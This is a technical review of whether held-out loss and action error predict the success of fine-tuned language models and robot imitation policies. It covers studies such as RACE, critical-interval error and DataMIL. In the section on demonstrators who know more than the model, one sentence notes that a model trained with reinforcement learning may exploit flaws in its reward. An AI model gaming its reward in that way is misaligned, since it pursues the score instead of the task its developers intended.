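| 128 × 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Training Olmo3-7B for more passes over the same data raised its validation loss substantially but more than doubled its accuracy. Accuracy stopped improving at about the point where a model could predict nearly every token of its training answers. With further passes, the smallest model lost more than half of its accuracy.

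Much of the improvement came from models learning to end their answers. Models trained for one pass finished only 24% of their answers within the length limit, against 89% after 32 passes, and an unfinished answer scores nothing. This failure barely affects held-out loss. In a 5,000-token solution, raising the probability of the final end marker from 1% to 99% lowers the average loss by less than 0.001 nats per token. Similarly, Cowling's frozen arm failed at one end of the task, which added little to the average error.

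Other studies of long reasoning answers also found that repetition helps. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), Qwen3-14B did better after eight passes over 2,500 examples than after one pass over 20,000, with the same number of updates. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that accuracy improved until the fifth or sixth pass and suggested that some overfitting helps because of exposure bias.

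The pattern also appears in shorter business tasks. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples of each of four customer tasks. Validation loss reached its minimum within about two passes through the data and then rose, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks, while the quality of the answers, as graded by another language model, held steady or improved. But the models often got worse at following general instructions, which the task scores did not show. Qwen3-8B, fully fine-tuned on a support task, fell from 0.73 to 0.34 on a test of general instruction following between two and eight passes.

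The same study found that held-out loss predicted judged quality well among one-pass runs that differed only in learning rate and batch size, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. The correlation disappeared on two tasks where the runs had nearly equal losses, so held-out loss seems more useful for rejecting a badly tuned run than for choosing between good ones. It was also unreliable for comparing model families. On some tasks, untuned Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but wrote worse answers. O'Neill and colleagues had refined the training answers until they passed the same judge, which probably makes loss and quality more likely to agree than on ordinary data.

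Keeping the last checkpoint of a run is hard to improve on. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, examined 75 runs, mostly on mathematics. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss was on average 0.76 percentage points less accurate than the last. This gap is small compared with robomimic's, where the same rule could pick a policy that almost never succeeded. Choosing by the accuracy of generated answers did better than choosing by loss, but showed no clear gain over the last checkpoint. The apparent gains from picking the most accurate checkpoint were largely luck. When Chang and colleagues picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the test questions, it beat the last one by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 on the other half.

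### Many good answers

A question can have thousands of good answers. Suppose 1,000 answers are equally good and writers choose among them at random. A model that gives one of them 99.9% of the time is almost always right, but its held-out loss is 13.8 nats because the writers usually chose a different answer. A model that spreads half its probability evenly over the good answers and half over bad ones has a lower loss, 7.6 nats, but is wrong half the time.

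Earlier theory assumes that the demonstration writer's policy belongs to a limited set. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) assumes only that the rule for which answers are correct belongs to a limited set, and shows that maximising likelihood can then fail. Its method learns to answer nearly as well as the writer, from an amount of data that grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible rules.

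Concentrating a model's probability on fewer answers can improve its writing. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to almost zero loss on a very small set of texts. When the models always chose the most probable next token, people preferred their long passages to those from a standard random sampling method, and the passages were more varied. Overconfidence alone can't explain this, since making the top token more probable doesn't change which token ranks first. In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that the training also reorders the candidate tokens depending on the context, and that sharpening the original model's probabilities did not reproduce the gain in variety.

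### Writers who know more than the model

Lower loss can also reward a model for guessing. The essay *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* considers demonstrators who have information that the model lacks. If $u$ is the missing information, the best possible imitator acts according to

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_u p(u\mid s)\,\pi_\beta(a\mid s,u).$$

Sampling from this is the same as guessing $u$ and then acting as confidently as a writer who knew it.

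If a support worker looks up each order before telling the customer which day a parcel will arrive, a model fine-tuned on the worker's replies may see only the customer's message. When five days are equally likely, the best imitator names one at random, which gives a loss of 1.6 nats on that word and a wrong answer 80% of the time. A model that replies 99% of the time that it cannot see the order, and otherwise names a day at random, has a loss of 6.2 nats on the same word. More demonstrations or a larger validation set won't correct this, because the workers who wrote those answers had looked up the orders too.

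Adding the order record to the prompt would solve this case, but the essay raises the concern that nobody can list everything a writer knew, and that the model gives no sign when something is missing. The essay attributes some of GPT-3's invented facts to this gap between what the writer knew and what the model knows, without an experiment that separates it from other causes. A model can also make the opposite error. If it is better than the writer at mental arithmetic, it will still use a calculator as often as the writer did. Reinforcement learning can correct both errors because misplaced confidence lowers the reward, but the model may exploit flaws in the reward.

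### Memorised training answers

Some developers care about memorisation for its own sake, because a model that repeats its training answers can reveal private or copyrighted text. A training loss near zero together with a rising held-out loss is good evidence that a model has memorised its examples, as in the runs by Kopiczko and colleagues, where the model could predict every training token. But a falling held-out loss doesn't rule out memorisation. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) tracked word-for-word memorisation in models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters and found that it rose sharply in the first few passes through the training data, often well before held-out loss reached its minimum.

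Bonnaire and colleagues found the reverse order in image generators: test loss rose before the network produced copies. An average over held-out answers can keep improving while the model memorises a few training answers. Slack and Al Moubayed therefore measure how many short word sequences from the training answers the model reproduces. This score rose before word-for-word memorisation did, and using it as an early warning to stop training reduced memorisation with little loss of performance.

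## Tests of better scores computed from held-out demonstrations

Held-out error may pick a poor policy because the recordings lack the necessary information or because the score uses them poorly. Averaging over all frames gives every moment the same weight, so a better formula might help without new rollouts. Two studies from 2026 propose such formulas and report that the resulting scores track policy success much more closely. An earlier study compared a wider range of substitutes for reward, including some that need rollouts.

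### Substitutes for reward

Imitation learning is useful mainly where nobody can write down a reward, yet researchers often tune it by comparing the rewards that many candidates earn in a simulator. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) tested tuning with substitute scores instead. They trained more than 10,000 policies on nine simulated tasks, five with walking or running robots and four with a robot hand that, for example, opens a door or hammers a nail. The learning methods were behaviour cloning, an adversarial method similar to DAC, and PWIL, which rewards a policy for staying close to the expert's states and actions. For each method and task, they tried 100 random combinations of *hyperparameters*, settings such as learning rate and network size. They then simulated a practitioner who tries 25 combinations, keeps the policy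 with the best substitute score, and only afterwards learns its return.

One substitute was the squared action error on either training or held-out demonstrations. Another was *state divergence*, the distance between the states the policy visits and those in the demonstrations. The study also tested a network that detects unfamiliar states, and the rewards that the adversarial method and PWIL construct during training.

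State divergence worked best for all three methods, and the policies it selected earned returns close to the demonstrator's. Computing it requires rollouts, but nobody has to judge them. Action error did worse, though it still selected policies with at least 75% of the expert's return in some combinations of method and task. Action error also favoured behaviour cloning when another method was better. Arnob and colleagues saw the same problem on a smaller scale with DAC.

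Computing the scores on held-out instead of training demonstrations made little difference, so Hussenot and colleagues suggest it might be better to train on all the demonstrations. This advice may not carry over to larger networks, since theirs had at most three hidden layers of 256 units. Their validation sets also had only five trajectories. On Cowling's arm, lower training loss went with lower success.

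The study also tested whether practitioners could choose hyperparameters on a similar task that has a reward. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the demonstrator, cloning settings chosen on a walking or running robot scored 85 on average on the hand tasks, but settings chosen on a hand task scored 37 on the walking and running robots. (The paper's text swaps these two directions, but its table of results is clear.) Settings for the adversarial method transferred less reliably. Those chosen on Hopper scored 8 on the door task, while those chosen on the door task itself scored 104. Choosing settings by state divergence on the task of interest worked better than transferring them, even from all the other tasks in the same group.

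### Scoring only the critical moments

In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compute action error only where accuracy matters. When a robot moves a bottle, the gripper has to line up precisely to grasp it, but can then carry it along a high or a low path. The carrying stage takes up most of the recording and varies most between demonstrations, so it accounts for most of the average error.

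First, an AI agent watches each held-out video and marks the critical intervals. An interval starts about 5 cm before a purposeful contact, or about 10 cm before a target that requires careful alignment. The agent also marks visibly risky manipulation, such as handling something fragile. If the operator needed several attempts, the agent keeps only the last.

The program then processes the policy's predictions as the robot would. Many robots smooth their motion by averaging the predictions that successive chunks make for the same moment:

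$$\bar a_t = \frac1H\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\hat a_{t\mid t-h} ,$$

where $\hat a_{t\mid t-h}$ is the action for step $t$ predicted from the observation $h$ steps earlier. The simulations used $H=8$.

Next, the method allows small differences in timing. Suppose the recorded gripper commands are 0, 0, 1, 1 and the policy predicts 0, 0, 0, 1, so the gripper closes one step late. Comparing the commands step by step gives a mean squared error of 0.25. *Dynamic time warping* can match each prediction to a recorded action up to one step earlier or later, if the order is preserved, which reduces the error here to zero.

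The final score is the median error over the critical frames. The plain error it is compared with is also a median, but over all frames, so the use of a median does not explain the difference between the two scores. The median hardly changes if a policy is badly wrong in a tenth of the critical frames, even though those frames may include the moment when the robot drops the bottle.

Huang and colleagues tested 27 policies in simulation, 25 of them variants of the vision-language-action model X-VLA, with 20 rollouts per policy on each of 12 tasks. The rank correlation with success was −0.87 for critical-interval error and −0.61 for plain error, where a more negative value means that lower error more reliably accompanies higher success. The policy with the lowest plain error succeeded in 10.8% of rollouts. The policy with the lowest critical-interval error, $\pi_{0.5}$, had the highest success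 rate of all, 53.3%.

The table shows two groups of X-VLA policies, with errors in thousandths.

| Varied setting | Success rate | Plain error | Critical-interval error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the data | 10.8% | 5.58 | 3.05 |
| 40% of the data | 17.9% | 5.69 | 2.90 |
| 60% of the data | 17.5% | 5.61 | 2.91 |
| 80% of the data | 20.0% | 5.91 | 2.89 |
| 100% of the data | 18.8% | 6.02 | 2.91 |
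| 20,000 updates | 7.5% | 8.51 | 3.65 |
| 40,000 updates | 12.9% | 7.84 | 3.38 |
| 60,000 updates | 22.5% | 6.53 | 2.93 |
| 80,000 updates | 25.8% | 6.12 | 2.79 |
| 100,000 updates | 27.5% | 5.87 | 2.77 |

When only the amount of data varied, plain error had a correlation of +0.90 with success rate, which is the wrong sign, while critical-interval error had a correlation of −0.70. Both correlations depend mostly on the policy trained on 20% of the data, which is clearly worse than the others. Plain error ranks it first, and critical-interval error ranks it last. The four policies trained on more data are practically tied, since with 240 rollouts each, the success rates have standard errors of about 2.5 percentage points.

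When the five policies differed in their number of updates, both scores ranked them perfectly. Ranking them by the number of updates would be just as accurate, and a practitioner knows that number without any held-out data.

Across all 27 policies, most of the improvement comes from using only the frames in the critical intervals. Measuring plain error only in those frames changed its correlation from −0.61 to −0.78, whereas smoothing alone gave −0.67 and time warping alone gave −0.68. The intervals don't have to be exact, because moving them by up to 40% of their length hardly weakened the correlation.

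Huang and colleagues used a real robot arm to test diffusion policies trained on 4, 8, 16 or 32 combinations of object and environment. They graded each trial on an ordered scale and turned pairwise comparisons into Elo ratings, as in chess. The table gives rank correlations between error and rating, each computed across four policies.

| Task and what was new in the test | Plain error | Critical-interval error |
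|---|---|---|
| Pouring water, environment | −0.80 | −1.00 |
| Pouring water, object | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Placing a computer mouse, environment | −0.80 | −1.00 |
| Placing a computer mouse, object | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Folding a towel, environment | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| Folding a towel, object | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Unplugging a charger, environment | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Unplugging a charger, object | −0.80 | −0.60 |

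Critical-interval error did better in five of the eight rows. The last row is probably a tie too, because the errors in the paper's appendix rank those four policies the same way under both scores.

With only four policies, a perfect ordering happens by chance one time in 24, and some of these orderings are weak evidence for the scores. In the towel test with new objects, the ratings are so close that the best policy would be expected to beat the worst in only 57% of comparisons. For pouring water, more training combinations always meant a higher rating, so the size of the training set would have ranked the policies just as well as either score. The mouse test in new environments is more convincing because critical-interval error put all four policies in the right order even though the one trained on 16 combinations was better than the one trained on 32.

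Different people recorded the training and held-out demonstrations for the towel and charger tasks. A policy may therefore have a high error because it moves like the people who recorded its training demonstrations. Huang and colleagues warn that their score requires consistent data collection.

### Learning the tolerance from the demonstrations

In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee use the demonstrations to determine how much accuracy each moment requires. For each held-out observation, they find the most similar observations in the held-out set and measure how much the recorded actions differ from one another. A chosen quantile of these differences becomes the threshold $\eta_t$. If the commands at three similar moments were 10, 13 and 14 mm, the differences would be 3, 1 and 4 mm, and taking the largest would give a threshold of 4 mm. The threshold is loose where successful actions vary widely,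 as in free movement.

A deviation $\delta_t$ within the threshold costs nothing, and a larger one lowers the score for that step:

$$p_t = \exp\!\Big(-\max\!\Big(\frac{\delta_t}{\eta_t}-1,\;0\Big)\Big), \qquad C_t = p_1 p_2\cdots p_t, \qquad \text{score} = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t .$$

This version covers a single kind of movement. The full method scores groups such as translation and rotation separately, then combines them. The running product $C_t$ reduces the weight of everything after a large error, since the robot would probably no longer be where the recording shows it.

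In a hypothetical five-step demonstration, the operator grasps an object at the third step. A wandering policy strays from the operator's path through the air but grasps accurately, while a fumbling policy follows the operator closely except at the grasp. Distances are in millimetres.

| Step | Threshold | Wandering: deviation | Wandering: $C_t$ | Fumbling: deviation | Fumbling: $C_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
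| 1, reach | 20 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, reach | 20 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, grasp | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.14 |
| 4, lift | 20 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 5, carry | 20 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Average | | 12.6 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 0.48 |

The fumbling policy's average deviation is a third of the wandering policy's, but RACE ranks the wandering policy higher. At the grasp, the fumbling policy's deviation is three times the threshold, so $p_3 = e^{-2} = 0.14$, and the product stays at 0.14.

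The score depends heavily on when an error occurs. The fumbling policy would score 0.14 if it made an equally serious error at the first step instead, and 0.83 if it made one at the last step. But dropping the ball beside the basket at the end ruins an attempt as much as missing the ball at the start. The effect is stronger in long demonstrations. If a policy scores 0.99 on each of 500 steps, the second half of the demonstration contributes less than a tenth of the total score.

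### Eighty training runs in simulation

Kim, Nah and Lee trained flow-matching policies on eight simulated two-armed tasks, with 500 demonstrations and ten random seeds per task. Each run produced 12 checkpoints, and they tested each checkpoint with 200 rollouts. They computed each score on ten successful trajectories.

The comparison included the *off-manifold norm*, based on an idea from Pan and colleagues. They observed that flow policies and their own two-step policy can outperform plain regression without a lower validation loss, and attributed this to more plausible actions in unfamiliar situations. The score collects the actions $A$ that experts took in similar states and measures the part of the predicted action $a$ that no weighted sum of them can produce:

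$$\lVert a - P_A a\rVert ,$$

where $P_A a$ is the closest such sum. If the experts all moved straight ahead at different speeds, a faster forward movement costs nothing, while a sideways movement counts in full. Moving backwards also costs nothing, however, and neither does an action of zero. For a robot that takes relative commands, a policy that never moves would therefore have a perfect score.

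The next table gives the average rank correlation within a training run. The researchers reversed the sign of the error measures, so here positive values are good.

| Score | Held-out demonstrations | Another policy's rollouts | Rollouts with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Off-manifold norm | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | −0.10 | −0.47 |
| Mean squared action error | −0.22 | −0.06 | 0.30 |

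Validation loss's average correlation of 0.52 combines six tasks where it ranked the checkpoints well with two where it ranked them the wrong way round. On the six, its correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.97 and averaged 0.91, slightly above RACE's 0.87. On the other two, they were −0.89 for sorting cans and −0.40 for making coffee. RACE's lead on demonstrations therefore comes from avoiding these two failures, which is valuable because nobody knows in advance which kind of task they have. The can-sorting failure was less serious than its correlation implies. The mean maximum rank violation there was only 0.07, which suggests that the checkpoints' success rates lay within about 15 percentage points of one another.

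Validation loss performed far worse as a score when the held-out trajectories came from another policy instead of the demonstrator. Even if all the other policy's recorded attempts succeeded, the loss on them can rise as training makes the learned policy more certain of the demonstrator's habits. RACE is less sensitive to this change because it takes its tolerance from the new trajectories. The rollout figures for can sorting need checking because they are almost identical to those for another task, cleaning up a drawer, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out can sorting changes the averages very little.

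The most direct test of the method applied two kinds of noise to one trained policy. Small noise at every step lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points, while larger noise only at bottlenecks, such as aligning a lid with its box, lowered it by 40 points. Squared error changed by 2.5% in both cases, but RACE's score fell by 1% with the small noise and 53% with the bottleneck noise. This is a simulated version of the example with one decisive step.

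Varying the threshold by state contributes more than the running product. On four tasks, the full method had a correlation of 0.76. Replacing the product with a simple average lowered it to 0.63, and using one fixed threshold for all states lowered it to 0.42.

RACE also has settings, including the number of similar observations and the quantile. The main results use settings chosen separately for each task. When all tasks used the same settings, the average correlation over all three kinds of held-out data fell from 0.80 to 0.69. If the researchers chose the task-specific settings by looking at success rates, 0.69 is the fairer estimate for a new task. It is still well above the off-manifold norm's average of 0.48.

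The real-robot tests used 1,800 rollouts of a Franka arm. For a diffusion policy on three tasks, validation loss and squared error both ranked the checkpoints in roughly the reverse order of their success, while RACE's ranking agreed with success on all three. For a fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$, the ordinary measures did moderately well and RACE did better. These tests again used task-specific settings, and they held out 30 demonstrations per task, which many laboratories would prefer to train on, compared with the 20 task demonstrations used for training.

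### Why the two studies disagree about plain error

Huang and colleagues found that plain action error ranked the checkpoints of a training run perfectly. But in *RACE*, its correlation with success had the wrong sign on five of the eight tasks. Several differences in design could explain the discrepancy.

The X-VLA policies trained on thousands of demonstrations of many tasks and were still at an early stage of learning, with success rising from 7.5% to 27.5% between checkpoints 20,000 updates apart. Almost any measure of progress would improve over such a run. The policies in *RACE* trained on 500 demonstrations of one task for 600 passes, which makes memorisation and small changes between late checkpoints much more likely.

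The studies also compute plain error differently. Huang and colleagues take the median over frames, which occasional large misses barely affect, while Kim, Nah and Lee take the mean, which a few large misses can dominate. The mean squared error of a policy that learns to commit to one of two good routes can therefore rise while its behaviour improves. The perfect correlation also comes from one series of five checkpoints, while the correlations with the wrong sign come from averages over ten runs per task.

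Memorisation cannot be the full explanation. On Cowling's arm and in the chess study, the training objective got worse on held-out data while action error stayed level or improved. In *RACE*, on four of the eight simulated tasks, the training objective correlated with success in the expected direction, while action error correlated in the wrong direction. No study has yet computed critical-interval error and RACE on the same checkpoints, so it is also unclear which is better.

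### Held-out loss as a guide to choosing data

Held-out loss can be useful even when it is too noisy to pick the best checkpoint. *DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) uses it to decide which recordings from a large, mixed collection will help a robot learn a new task.

The simplest version trains 10,000 small policies, each on a random tenth of the collection, and measures each policy's loss on five demonstrations of the new task. It then fits a linear model that scores every recorded trajectory by how much including it tends to lower this loss. The final policy trains on the highest-scoring tenth. Each trajectory is included in about 1,000 of the training runs and left out of the other 9,000, so much of the noise in individual losses averages out.

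On four simulated tasks, they compared this with the same procedure using success in rollouts instead of held-out loss. Choosing by held-out loss gave only slightly lower success. On one task, moving an object past a wall, training on the selected data gave about seven times the success rate of training on the whole collection. Much of that collection came from a half-trained agent, so it contained many plainly unhelpful recordings, and rejecting those is easier than ranking similar policies.

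Training thousands of large policies would take too much computation, so for large policies the researchers directly compute how the held-out loss would change if each recording had slightly more weight. This calculation needs a score that changes smoothly with the policy's parameters, so it uses held-out loss rather than a count of successes. On ten harder simulated tasks, policies trained on the selected recordings had an average success rate of 37.8%, compared with 27.7% for training on all the recordings and 36.4% for the best competing selection method. On real robots, the average was 61.0%, compared with 40.0% for the best competitor. The real-robot results come from one training run per method and between 14 and 39 trials per setting.

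Dass and colleagues also found that doubling the weight of the moments just before a grasp improved data selection on the harder simulated tasks. This supports the idea behind critical intervals, although the weights here help choose the training data rather than which policy to keep.

### What held-out demonstrations leave out

If two policies make the same predictions on the held-out observations, any score computed only from those predictions must be the same for both, though the policies may act differently everywhere else. For example, the two gripper policies both output zero in every recorded state, so no choice of frames, threshold or average can distinguish them. State divergence could distinguish them because it uses rollouts.

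RACE's thresholds also only approximate the errors a robot can tolerate. If an operator always passes a red ball on the left out of habit, the threshold there is tight, and a policy that passes safely on the right gets a lower score. Critical-interval error has the same weakness when a policy grasps an object in a way that no demonstration includes. It would probably also miss cases where the policy never starts moving, since its intervals begin shortly before contact and leave out the frames where the arm is at rest.

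These scores also do not estimate a success rate. A RACE score of 0.48 does not mean that a policy succeeds 48% of the time, and the best of 12 checkpoints may still be too unreliable to use. Off-policy evaluation aims to estimate return, but it needs recorded rewards. Kim, Nah and Lee therefore propose RACE for deciding which checkpoints to run. In their simulations with held-out demonstrations, the best of the 12 checkpoints was among RACE's top five in 95% of runs, compared with 75% for validation loss and 42% for a random choice.
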